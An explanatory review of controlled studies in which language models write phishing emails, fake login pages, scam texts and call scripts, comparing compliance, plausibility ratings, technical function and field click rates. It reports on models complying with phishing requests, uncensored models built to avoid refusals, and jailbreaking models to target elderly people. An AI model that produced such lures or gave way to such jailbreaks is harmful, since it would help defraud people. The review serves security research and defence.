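# Phishing content written by large language models: what controlled studies found, lure by lure

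## What would show that a language model can phish?

Phishing is deceiving someone, usually by message, into clicking a link, giving up a password or other data, or paying. Official definitions stress the disguise. For example, the *phishing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's computer security glossary describes a fraudulent solicitation by someone who poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, of just over a million attacks in the first three months of 2025.

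A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce new text on request. Many fraudsters used to lack the skill or time to write fluent, well-targeted prose. Since 2023, researchers have asked these models for phishing emails, fake login pages, scam texts and call scripts, and have measured the results. Published success rates range from under 4% to over 96%, largely because the tests measure different things.

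### The parts of a lure

A lure is the content that deceives the recipient: an email, a text message, a web page, a call script or a whole conversation. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides the text of a lure into four parts. In an email that claims to come from an office canteen, for example, the pretext (the made-up situation that gives the recipient a reason to believe the message) is a change of menu. The requested action is to fill in a form, the persuasive cue is a closing date, and a link lets the recipient open the form.

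Researchers mostly base persuasive cues on six principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to comply with authority, to hurry when something is scarce, to copy what others do (social proof), to oblige those they like, to return favours (reciprocity) and to stick to what they have already agreed to (consistency). Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) used these principles in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, both to write emails by hand and to instruct the model.

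Generic phishing sends the same message to many people. Spear phishing uses a message written for one recipient using information about that person, and lateral phishing appears to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. Phishing by text message is called smishing, by phone call vishing, and by QR code quishing. Fake login pages are usually for credential harvesting, which means capturing and storing the user name and password that a victim types. Criminals often set up these pages from a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files.

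### The systems under test

The simplest system in these tests is a chatbot, which takes a typed request and returns text. It can return a web page too, since a web page is code and code is text, but somebody else has to save the files and see whether they run. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a tester can give it a screenshot of the page to imitate. A coding agent is a model connected to tools with which it writes, runs and corrects software. The agents that Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested could create files, run scripts and read the resulting error messages, with no person approving each step. (These are ways of using a model more than separate kinds of model. The same one may serve in all three roles.)

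Who runs the model also matters, because a company that keeps a commercial model on its own servers can watch what users request and cut them off. Anyone can copy an openly downloadable model and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see what it is used for. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used downloadable models to write the personalised emails in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, partly because they assumed an attacker who wanted secrecy.

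A refusal is a response in which a model declines to produce what the user asked for, typically with a sentence of apology. Developers train most commercial models to refuse requests that look harmful. An uncensored model is an openly downloadable model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses.

### Four levels of evidence

A phishing attempt can pass three out of four tests and still fail. Suppose a model agrees to write the canteen email, a panel of judges finds it entirely believable, and the link opens a form that saves whatever a visitor types. The email then goes to a thousand employees who have never opened a message from the canteen, and nobody clicks the link.

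| What the test can establish | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| The model complies | Compliance rate: the share of requests it fulfils |
| Judges find the lure plausible | Rating of a page's similarity to the original, or of a message's credibility |
| The lure works technically | Execution test: run it and see what happens |
| People act on it | Click rate or data-entry rate |

*PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the first three tests to the same material, so their results can be compared directly. The researchers sent 30,192 requests for imitation login pages to 14 models and got an answer to 96.8%. Of those answers, 96.2% displayed as a usable page. When 61 online participants compared a sample of the pages with the real ones, the mean rating was 2.02 on a scale from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). Of the pages that displayed, 10,889 (38.7%) captured and stored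 a test password from end to end, equal to 36% of the original requests. The 96.2% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers regenerated 9,383 poor results with refined requests before the final count.

A model's compliance with a request is easy to measure but is weak evidence that it can phish. Ji and colleagues counted any output as an answer, including the plain login pages with no brand name that GPT-5 often produced. Heiding and colleagues also point out that a good phishing email and an honest one may differ only in the sender's intention. A request for a phishing email may therefore contain nothing that marks it as fraud, so the compliance rate depends heavily on what the testers asked for and how.

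Nor does readiness to answer go with skill. The uncensored models in *PhishGen* answered at least 98.3% of requests, yet for every one of them fewer than half of the usable pages worked. GPT-4.1 answered about 95%, and 89.7% of its usable pages worked. Malloy and Tegawende list results for 37 models, of which 16 never produced a site that ran; they attribute only two of those failures to refusal. (Counting refusals is less simple than it sounds. Their methods section reports that no model refused, and their results name two that did.)

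In rating studies, people judge the emails. Francia and colleagues showed 180 working adults in the United States a series of model-written phishing emails and collected 1,436 evaluations. The mean rating for convincingness was 60.2 out of 100, and in 36.9% of responses the participant chose "open the link" as the action they would take. The researchers warn that their design cannot estimate real click rates. Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, no link was live, and the form made them pick one of four actions, with no option to ignore the email. An estimate based on the survey could be too high or too low, because forewarned people may be more suspicious than usual, but they also read every message to the end, which hardly anyone does with an inbox.

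Some ratings studies guard against part of this problem. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), each participant saw three phishing emails, either all model-written or all from real attacks, and two harmless ones, so the researchers could check whether people found the phishing more suspicious than ordinary mail. They collected ratings instead of sending the personalised lures to their targets, which would raise substantial ethical concerns. Automated similarity scores are further removed from human judgement. Malloy and Tegawende compared screenshots pixel by pixel, but nobody knows how many mismatched pixels would make a visitor hesitate.

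A low rating doesn't rule out success, either. Francia and colleagues mention earlier research in which people fell for crude attacks as well as polished ones. A clumsy email about the canteen might work quite well if it arrives on the day everyone is expecting a new menu.

The standard of proof for the technical level has varied considerably. Earlier evaluations mostly inspected the generated code for features such as a login form. Ji and colleagues loaded each page in an automated browser, submitted invented credentials and checked whether a file on the test server then held them. The most common failure in their results was a server that reported success but stored nothing, which looking at the page would not reveal. Malloy and Tegawende required only that the code run without errors and show a page. A site that "worked" therefore means something different in each study. Neither result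 covers use outside the laboratory, where a fake page needs an address on the internet and a reason for anyone to visit it.

Phishing also has a technical side, because the email has to be delivered. When Heiding and colleagues tried ordinary spam as a comparison message, many email programs blocked it, so the researchers had to revise the text until it got through.

Only the last level concerns what people do. The click rate is the share of recipients who open the link, and the data-entry rate is the share who then type something into the page it opens. The data-entry rate is stricter, because a person may click out of curiosity and close the page at once. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university, measured data entry, and the researchers questioned 34 people who had typed information into the simulated attack.

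### How a field experiment works

To measure behaviour, researchers send simulated phishing messages to people going about their ordinary business. They assign the messages at random so that the groups receiving them differ in little else. Czybik and colleagues could not fully randomise their study of 7,741 employees of a German university, because they found public information online for only 4,010 of them. The rest could not receive personalised emails, so the researchers randomly assigned each of them one of two generic messages, one written by a person and the other by a model. Of the 4,010, they randomly chose 100 to receive emails personalised by hand and 600 to receive the generic messages; the remaining 3,310 received emails personalised by a model. People with a visible web presence may be warier or busier than people without one, so the researchers needed the 600 to separate the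 effect of the message from the effect of the audience.

A click rate is hard to interpret without comparison groups. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of the people who received fully model-written emails clicked, compared with 12% of a control group that received an ordinary phishing email. The control group's low rate shows that the participants would not click on just anything, which could otherwise have explained the 54%. A group that received an email written by human experts also clicked at a rate of 54%, so the model did about as well as the experts.

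The experts, though, wrote one email for their whole group, while the model wrote a separate one for each person from a profile of that person, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the author from the effect of tailoring. The groups were also small enough, with 101 participants split among four, that one person's click changes a group's click rate by about four percentage points. The researchers had calculated beforehand that 100 to 125 people would be enough to detect a large effect, and the gap between 12% and 54% is large. But the gap between 54% and the 56% for emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited is smaller than the change one click would make.

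These studies depend on some concealment, because people who know that a particular email is a test will not behave naturally. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* sets out conditions under which an American ethics board may waive or alter informed consent. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver or alteration must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study must be impracticable without it. Whenever possible, researchers should also debrief participants, giving them a full explanation afterwards.

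Heiding and colleagues went through such a board. Their participants were volunteers who signed up for a five-dollar gift card or donation and expected targeted marketing emails; they learned the real purpose at the end. Czybik and colleagues had no ethics board to apply to, which they describe as common in Europe. They obtained approval from data protection officers, the university administration and the elected staff council, and ran the experiment inside the university's compulsory security training. Employees gave no individual consent and could not opt out. The researchers gave them a general warning a week before the first emails, which probably made some more careful, and debriefed them a week after the last.

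The link in such an experiment leads to a harmless landing page, and a server records the visit. The page in the German study explained the exercise and gave advice on spotting phishing, while Heiding and colleagues used theirs to ask visitors why they had clicked. Revealing the test at once protects participants but prevents researchers from learning whether they would have entered a password.

A click rate can be calculated per email sent, per email delivered or per person, so the denominator needs checking. Czybik and colleagues state that they count clicks per delivered email, and three of their four main rates match that definition. The fourth, their headline rate of 10.0% for emails personalised by a model, is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the 3,177 emails delivered gives 10.4%.

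## Which types of lure have been tested?

Most of the tests use email. Chen and colleagues, whose review first appeared in August 2025 and now includes work from 2026, selected 56 core studies from 10,400 records. Twenty of the 56 have "email" in their titles. Another five mention spear phishing, or targeted or personalised phishing, without naming a channel. Three titles mention text messages and three mention phone calls. Only one mentions QR codes, and it is also among the twenty because the study tested ordinary emails too. Three studies concern live or extended conversations, including one on scam chatbots. Most of the other titles use general terms such as "phishing" or "social engineering", so the number of email studies is higher than twenty.

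Not all 56 core studies in Chen and colleagues' review test a lure. Eighteen appear in the review's table of defences, most of which are programs for detecting phishing, although some of those 18 studies also produced lures. Another core study is about spam reviews, and one with "phish" in its title is about stealing private information from language models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the field covers some channels more thoroughly than others, and that they had too little data on text messages, QR codes and phone calls to compare them properly with email.

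The review also leaves out web pages, images and attachments, so the evidence on fake login pages comes mainly from Ji and colleagues and from Malloy and Tegawende.

### Channels

Czybik and colleagues sorted nine earlier studies by whether the model tailored its emails to each recipient. They class five as generic phishing and four as spear phishing. The five generic studies all have participants, from 112 people in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early comparison of GPT-4's emails with human-designed ones, to 36,699 in the study by Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*. For the four spear-phishing studies the participant column is blank. (The counting is a bit uneven. One generic study gets credit for 160 students who only gave their opinions of emails, while two of the spear-phishing studies also used human raters and get none.)

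Their list omits the spear-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which did have participants. The experiment has since been published in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), so anyone counting studies by title could count it twice.

The line between generic and tailored lures isn't sharp. Czybik and colleagues classify the lures in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* as generic because employees received fixed templates. But the university's simulation software could add details such as employees' names, and one template appeared to come from the recipient's own supervisor.

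The main field evidence on QR codes comes from Weinz and colleagues. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, describe that experiment as a simulation in three real organisations with traditional, QR-based and model-written variants. If the QR-based and model-written emails were separate variants, as this description suggests, the experiment measured responses to each but did not test QR codes in model-written emails.

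Most work on text messages has tested only whether they seem plausible. In a 2024 study, separate from their later one on email, Francia and colleagues asked people to judge text messages written by models and by humans. Work on phone calls has also tested whether people disclose information. Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) built an automated caller that obtained sensitive information from participants, some of whom had received an explicit warning. Chen and colleagues still consider it unclear whether a model's ability to adapt to a victim's replies changes what the victim does.

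*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) covers the widest range of lures. Two researchers extracted about 42 recurring scenarios from industry and law-enforcement reports, noting whom the sender impersonates, the pretext, the requested action and the source of urgency in each. The scenarios cover web pages, emails, text messages and calls, and include fake invoices, malicious attachments, image-based emails and QR codes. Language models then turned the scenarios into requests. These and a roughly equal number of harmless requests make up a collection of 70,015.

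The test itself was much smaller. The researchers gave 800 requests, 200 per channel, to eight downloadable models and assessed whether the answers were usable as phishing. They don't report running the pages or showing the messages to people. They break the results down by channel but not by scenario, so their figures can't show whether models handle a fake invoice better than, say, an urgent account warning.

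| Lure type | Main studies | Highest level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | *Devising and Detecting Phishing*; Czybik and colleagues; Weinz and colleagues; Heiding and Lermen | People act on it (clicks) |
| Lateral phishing email | *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | People act on it (data entry) |
| Spear-phishing email | Heiding and colleagues; Czybik and colleagues; *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | People act on it (clicks) |
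| Email with a QR code | Weinz and colleagues | People act on it, though perhaps not with model-written text |
| Text message | Francia and colleagues (2024); Mishra and colleagues | Judges find it plausible |
| Phone call or other live conversation | Figueiredo and colleagues; Mishra and colleagues | People act on it (disclosure in an experiment) |
| Fake login page | Ji and colleagues; Malloy and Tegawende | It works technically |
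| Attachment, image or fake invoice | Mishra and colleagues | The model complies |

The row for fake login pages is cautious because no model built the page where employees typed data in the lateral phishing experiment. That page belonged to the university's existing training platform. Ji and colleagues did use human participants, but only to compare fake pages with the originals.

### Themes

The two large university experiments provide no evidence on how well models write a fake password-reset notice, one of the most familiar phishing lures. Czybik and colleagues sent one, but people wrote it by adapting a template from earlier training campaigns to the university's file-sharing service. For the model-written generic email, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for three drafts and chose an invitation to a survey about internal communication. The two generic emails therefore differed in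 theme as well as author, and either could explain a difference, or the lack of one, between their click rates.

For the personalised emails, Czybik and colleagues invented senders in five categories: academic collaboration, conferences, training, institutional programmes and international exchange. One model picked a sender to suit the recipient's profile, and another chose the topic and wrote the email. Most were conference invitations, requests to collaborate, seminar announcements or messages about administrative matters. The researchers caution that the mix would probably differ in a company or a government office.

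The lateral phishing experiment took its themes from past attacks on the university. One email was a supervisor's request for information about professional development, another was an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse from an official-looking address, and the third was an offer of a remote job from an unfamiliar colleague. The university's security team considered job offers the most common scheme it faced. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote all three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the human versions to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, which makes this a cleaner comparison of the two writers. The security team had also seen fake credential renewals and threats to close email accounts, but the experiment did not test those.

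The evidence is weaker for themes aimed at private individuals. Heiding and Lermen asked models for phishing messages about bank notices, government benefits and a grandchild in distress, but these requests tested only whether the models would comply. They also sent model-written emails to older volunteers. The example they publish offers free coffee at a charity event, which is a gentler lure than a message about a grandchild in trouble. They used several templates, so others may have been closer to the bank or benefit themes.

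*GuardPhish* extends the list to failed deliveries, tax threats and refunds.

### Brands, targets and languages

Ji and colleagues asked for imitations of four brands, one from each of the sectors that the Anti-Phishing Working Group lists as most targeted: Amazon for shopping, PayPal for payments, Facebook for social media and Wells Fargo for banking. The Wells Fargo login page is a harder test because its design is considerably more complex than the others. The researchers avoided regional and less prominent brands because a poor imitation might only mean that the model had seen little of the brand in training. This is a sensible control, but it means the study doesn't show how well models imitate a local bank or a regional shop.

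*PhishGen* also leaves out the brands that criminals impersonate most, by one count. In the late-2024 ranking that Mishra and colleagues take from the same industry body, Microsoft accounted for 29% of impersonations, Google for 19% and Apple for 12%, ahead of Amazon at 8% and Facebook's parent company at 6%. Such rankings vary, and *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* cites another company's 2023 list with Walmart at the top. The four brands in *PhishGen* are better read as examples of four kinds of site than as a sample of what criminals copy.

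University employees are the best-studied targets. The lateral phishing experiment included student workers and 1,386 supervisors, and the German one covered researchers, administrators, technical staff and working students. Education is a frequent target of real attacks. Universities are also convenient for researchers, and both of these already ran phishing exercises that the experiments could join. Heiding and Lermen are unusual in testing older people. They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Members of a computer club may well be more comfortable with email than others their age. Chen and colleagues also list papers on healthcare workers and senior managers, but both are about defending those groups.

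Nearly all of these studies are in English, or at least give no sign of another language. But Czybik and colleagues sent a bilingual survey invitation, in English and the local language, so it's impossible to tell which version persuaded anyone. Chen and colleagues' core studies also include a 2024 framework by Guo and Fan for generating phishing emails across languages. Heiding and Lermen argue that models let fraudsters overcome language barriers, but they used only English prompts and list this as a limitation.

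Searches of recent preprints (papers posted before formal publication) found no study from the past year in which models write phishing in languages other than English. The closest, *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and asked three models to classify them. All three wrongly flagged more of the legitimate emails after translation. The test included only nine phishing emails per language, too few to show much about how well the models detect phishing, and it did not examine whether models can write convincing phishing in these languages.

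### Images and documents

Image models can now produce plausible invoices, receipts and official notices. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes the risk that such a document could add a convincing layout to convincing phishing text, but doesn't test it. The same searches found no experiment that sent people a model-made image as a phishing lure. The evidence so far consists of the requests in *GuardPhish* and some studies of forged documents outside phishing.

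Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available families of image models. The models could imitate the surface look of an identity document but not the structural and forensic features that would make it authentic. This should help banks detect fake passports, but it offers less protection against phishing, because someone who opens a fake invoice on a phone has no forensic tools and may only glance at it.

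People who look closely can also mistake genuine documents for fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants judged real and synthetic images as possible legal evidence, and wrongly called genuine receipts and lists synthetic 51.3% of the time. Their reasons included creases, warping and uneven alignment, which are normal in photographs of crumpled paper. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines a similar question among people who handle financial documents for a living. Both studies concern people asked to look for fakes, while someone who receives a phishing email is probably busy with other work.

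## Do people click on mass emails written by a model?

People do click on generic emails written by a model, at rates that have ranged from 3.7% to somewhere between 30% and 44% in experiments since 2023. It is less clear how models compare with human writers. Human writers easily beat GPT-4 in the earliest experiment, but humans and models have roughly tied in most of the later ones.

### A gift card for volunteers

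*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, posted in 2023, contains the earliest of these experiments. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues published a revised version in 2024 as *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*. They tested GPT-4, which newer models have long outperformed.

The researchers recruited volunteers with flyers and mailing lists around university campuses. On the sign-up form, they asked about hobbies, recent purchases and newsletters, and told people to expect targeted marketing emails. Bots also filled out the form, so the researchers discarded responses completed in under 30 seconds and checked that the remaining people had a link to the university, which left 112 participants.

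The form was meant to personalise the emails. But the answers had few themes in common, and a single offer would make the comparison easier, so every email concerned a Starbucks gift card. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 28. The control group received an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. The other three each received an email written by GPT-4, one written by people using a method called the V-Triad, or one that combined the two.

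The V-Triad is a set of rules for writing deceptive messages by hand, with real phishing emails as its raw material. It has three criteria:

- Credibility is whether the message looks genuine. A familiar logo or the recipient's name can help.
- Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive the message. An email about next semester's timetable will fail with students at a different university, however genuine it looks.
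- Customisability, a slightly odd name, is whether an email or website behaves as people expect when they use it. Marketing emails normally have an unsubscribe link, so the V-Triad email had one.

| Email | Clicked, all participants | Clicked, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad combined | 43% | 81% |

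Accounts of this experiment usually give its results as ranges, such as 30–44% for GPT-4. The ranges come from two ways of counting participants and are not margins of error. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the researchers' follow-up message and claimed their reward, although all had said they wanted it. The researchers suspected that some of the others hardly read their email, so they calculated a second, higher set of rates that excluded people who had neither clicked nor replied.

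The second count, which covers only active participants, probably overstates the click rates. It includes everyone who clicked but leaves out people who saw through the email and then ignored the follow-up. The effect is largest for the combined email, whose rate rises from 43% to 81% with the same number of clicks. This implies that only about 15 of the group's roughly 28 members counted as active. Among all participants, the combined email's click rate was 26 percentage points below that of the V-Triad alone. Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that the combined approach did almost as well as the V-Triad alone, or better, holds only among active participants.

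*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), an essay by the same researchers, gives single figures for this experiment of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the combination. These are the midpoints of the ranges, and no group clicked at those rates by either method of counting.

GPT-4's email got about three more clicks than the existing phishing email, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The V-Triad email got about eleven more clicks than GPT-4's, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

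The absolute click rates are a poor guide to how people treat phishing emails in real inboxes. Participants had signed up to receive marketing emails in return for a gift card, and then received an email offering a gift card. Anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. But a footer in every email explained that it came from a research study and not from Starbucks, though only one person mentioned the footer afterwards. All four groups were treated the same way, so none of this changes their ranking, but the researchers expect an arbitrary phishing email to get fewer clicks in real life than the 19% in their control group.

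The emails also differed in more than their writing. The researchers added a logo to the V-Triad email and to the combined one, and both named the recipient's university. GPT-4's email left the university out, but a small change to the request fixed this. So part of the human advantage in 2023 came from presentation and from relevance that the model could have supplied. GPT-4 also had human help, because people had picked the brand and the offer before it wrote anything.

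Participants gave conflicting reasons for clicking or not clicking. The free gift card attracted some and made others suspicious, since companies don't usually give things away. Eight people mentioned the sender's address, which was a researcher's personal account, though they may have checked it only after the researchers asked.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what each kind of email would cost an attacker. They valued an hour of the attacker's time at $34.55, the average hourly wage in the United States, and divided the cost of preparing the emails by the number of people likely to click. On these assumptions, GPT-4's email would break even if each click brought in nine cents. The existing phishing email would need 41 cents, the combined email $1.52 and the V-Triad email $4.60. An email written by a model can therefore have a much lower click rate than the alternatives and still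 cost the least per click.

The size of the gap depends on some generous accounting. The estimate allows 590 minutes for the V-Triad emails and five for GPT-4's. The 590 minutes come from the time participants took to fill in the sign-up form, as a stand-in for an attacker's research. But the V-Triad email used very little of what they wrote, and GPT-4's email relied on the same choice of brand without any charge for it. A fairer comparison would leave the model cheaper, though probably by much less. (The calculation also treats every click as a success.)

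By the following year, Heiding and colleagues had produced fully automated emails that did as well as the experts'. But the model tailored each email to its recipient, so this result can't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

### Six emails to one workforce

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* tested 9,129 employees who had not volunteered for the study. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote a version of the supervisor's request, the eclipse-glasses offer and the job offer, and each employee received one of these six emails. The percentages below are shares of all recipients.

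| Theme | Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
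| All themes | Human | 4,652 | 50.7% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All themes | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 49.8% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

The researchers compared the two writers using t-tests, which measure a difference against the variation expected from chance alone. Running many tests will produce some false positives, so they also applied a correction that limits the share of false positives among the significant results.

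GPT-4's eclipse email did significantly better than the human-written one at every stage (t = 2.44 for opening, 3.67 for clicking and 2.59 for entering data). Significantly more people opened the human-written job offer than GPT-4's (t = 3.99), but the differences in clicks and data entry could have been due to chance. The two versions of the supervisor's request did not differ significantly at any stage.

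The published results also list GPT-4's overall lead in clicks as significant, which looks like a mistake. The t-value is 1.84, below the roughly 1.96 that a standard two-sided test requires, and that claim doesn't appear in the article's text. The click results across all three themes are best read as a tie.

People decide whether to open an email before they read it, so the human job offer's lead of seven percentage points in opening rate must come from something visible in the inbox, such as the subject line or the opening words, or from a difference between the two groups of employees. That lead didn't help the sender, because only 8.2% of the people who opened the human version clicked, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4's. With the eclipse emails, 25.6% of those who opened GPT-4's version clicked, compared with 18.5% for the human one, so the message itself probably did make a difference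 there.

The email's theme made far more difference than its writer. About 21.5% of recipients clicked the link in the supervisor's email and 4.7% clicked the one in the job offer, regardless of who wrote them. About half of those who clicked in the supervisor's email then entered data on the linked page, compared with fewer than a quarter for the job offer. The sender changed along with the theme, from the recipient's own boss to a stranger in the same organisation, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

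Questionnaire respondents rated several possible influences on a scale from 1 to 5, and the internal email address scored highest, with a mean of 4.77. Confidence in the sender's identity scored 4.51 and relevance 4.35. Urgency, which the researchers had asked both writers to include, scored only 3.43. All but one respondent said they had scrutinised the email in some way, and some had looked for typos or strange characters, but there was little to catch because the address was internal and the link led to a domain associated with the university. Only 34 of the 463 people who had entered data replied, so these answers may not be typical, but they would explain why it mattered so little who had written the text.

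Luck also played a part, because some respondents had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier on the day they received an email about it.

Employees who supervised others clicked on the supervisor's request less often than the workforce as a whole (19.0% against 21.5%), and only three of the 444 who received the job offer clicked on it. They clicked on the eclipse email more often than the workforce did (13.7% against 8.4%). Student workers were the most likely of any job category to enter data, at 6.8%. Staff in IT and information security clicked slightly more than average, at 13.4%, though only 27 of them clicked.

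This university runs phishing exercises every month, sends a scam warning every week and requires security training every year. But the simulated emails bypassed its filters, and the training seems to have taught people to distrust outsiders and bad spelling, which would not have helped them here.

### Larger experiments

The largest experiment, by Weinz and colleagues, reached 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. According to Chen and colleagues, Weinz's team used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, and tailored the emails to each organisation using public information. The emails therefore fall somewhere between a true mass mailing and spear phishing.

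Czybik and colleagues report that the model-written emails achieved click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and in some cases did better than traditional phishing. That rate is high for a model of that age, but it comes from the places where the emails worked best, and a small company's rate is based on few people, so it would be wrong to apply the 30% to the full 36,699.

In the same experiment, Weinz and colleagues found that emails with QR codes drew roughly as much engagement as those that displayed a link, even though scanning a code takes more effort than clicking. Chen and colleagues point out that a QR code also hides the web address, one of the few things a careful reader could check. The comparison between QR codes and links concerns how an email delivers its link, so it doesn't show whether a model writes better than a person.

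In the 7,741-person university study, which used GPT-4o for its generic email, Czybik and colleagues recorded clicks on 3.7% of delivered model-written emails and 4.1% of delivered human-written ones. The 3.7% is the lowest rate for a model in any of these experiments, and GPT-4o is newer than the models that Weinz and colleagues and *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* used. Employees had received a warning the week before, and the researchers suggest that some staff were on holiday or no longer used their accounts. Two 2024 campaigns at the same university, both using human-written password-reset emails, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%.

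Two other studies often appear alongside these, but they are weaker evidence about clicks. Sniegowski's study had 23,743 participants and used models given additional training for the task. Czybik and colleagues describe it as a large real-world experiment, but the finding they report from it is that the emails often seemed more believable because they were polished and suited their context. Olea and colleagues asked 160 undergraduates what they thought of phishing emails, and the students often thought the model-written ones were legitimate.

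Czybik and colleagues conclude from the students' answers that such emails are good enough for a phishing campaign. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, a skilled professional and a capable model each wrote a version of the job offer, and fewer than 5% of recipients clicked on either version.

### Why the winner changes

Human-written emails reflect a wide range of skill. In the gift-card experiment, people wrote both the least successful email and the most successful one, and GPT-4's fell in between. A comparison with only the existing phishing email would have favored GPT-4. The communications professional at the American university represented the upper end of human writing ability, but writing clear, persuasive emails to staff is a different skill from deception, which is the sole subject of the V-Triad's rules.

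Some early models wrote less convincing phishing emails than people did. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which participants judged whether emails were genuine. Human-written phishing fooled them more often than phishing by GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. At around that time, IBM's security researchers also compared a model with human phishers. Heiding and colleagues report that the model did well but the humans did slightly better. Better models probably explain some of the later ties between models and humans, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that nobody can say how much.

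An email's theme can hide or exaggerate a difference between writers. This may have happened when Czybik and colleagues found nearly equal results for a survey invitation and a password reset. Chen and colleagues cite research in which participants recognised phishing more easily when it relied on scarcity, and less easily when it added an appeal to authority. That is consistent with the success of the supervisor's email, although people who recognise phishing in a test may still click on it in their inbox.

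*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* solved this problem by matching the themes, but this also evened out choices that a skilled phisher would normally make, such as the sender and the subject. The V-Triad email may well have won because of such choices. With them matched, the emails differed mostly in wording, where a tie is most likely.

Click rates also depend on the setting. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed three years of phishing simulations at 36 organisations, with more than 68,000 delivered emails, and found large differences in the results, for example between industry sectors. We may therefore learn very little about two models by comparing a 4% click rate among university employees who have just had a warning with a 30% rate in a small company. A comparison between writers has to come from a single experiment in which both face the same audience.

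With 9,129 employees, researchers can estimate quite precisely how six particular emails performed, but not how GPT-4 compares with professional writers, because each writer contributed only one email per theme. GPT-4's success with the eclipse theme might be the result of one good draft. Heiding and colleagues note that a model can give different answers to the same request, and they tried several requests before choosing their GPT-4 email. Czybik and colleagues picked the best of three drafts. To find out which writer is better, researchers would need to give people and models the same long list of themes and send out everything they wrote, including the bad drafts.

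## Does tailoring an email to its recipient make it work better?

Tailoring probably helps, though by less than the best-known figure. In the largest experiment, emails that a model had tailored to each recipient got between one and a half and two times as many clicks as generic emails to similar people, while the published headline figure is 2.74 times. It's less clear whether a model can tailor an email as well as a person can. In the two experiments that compared them, the model did as well as human experts in one and much worse in the other.

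### Emails that nobody sent

Spear phishing used to be slow because an attacker had to research each victim and write to them individually, so it was mostly worthwhile against people with a lot of money or power. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) argued that language models would remove this limit by making the research and writing so cheap that an attacker could send a tailored email to anybody.

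To show how little tailoring costs, Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019 and had GPT-3.5 condense them into short biographies. Hazell then used OpenAI's models to write a separate email to each of more than 600 members. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, and the main steps took only a few hours.

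Hazell also compared drafts by successive models. GPT-3's draft could have been sent to any MP, and GPT-3.5's was rather vague, but GPT-4's mentioned the MP's earlier career and family background. Some passages sound contrived, as Hazell admits. The emails were never sent, so the study has no click rate. MPs also have unusually full public biographies, and an attacker writing to a payroll clerk has far less information to use.

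A later study, *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024), gave agents only a target's email address and let them search the web for other details. On average, an agent running on GPT-4o finished each of the study's tasks within ten seconds, for about two cents. In a user study with 60 participants, up to 46.67% clicked the link, according to the paper's introduction. The abstract instead gives 46.67% as an increase in the click rate, so it would be unwise to compare this number with results from field experiments. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, which took its details from public social media, collected only ratings, not clicks.

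### A tie among volunteers

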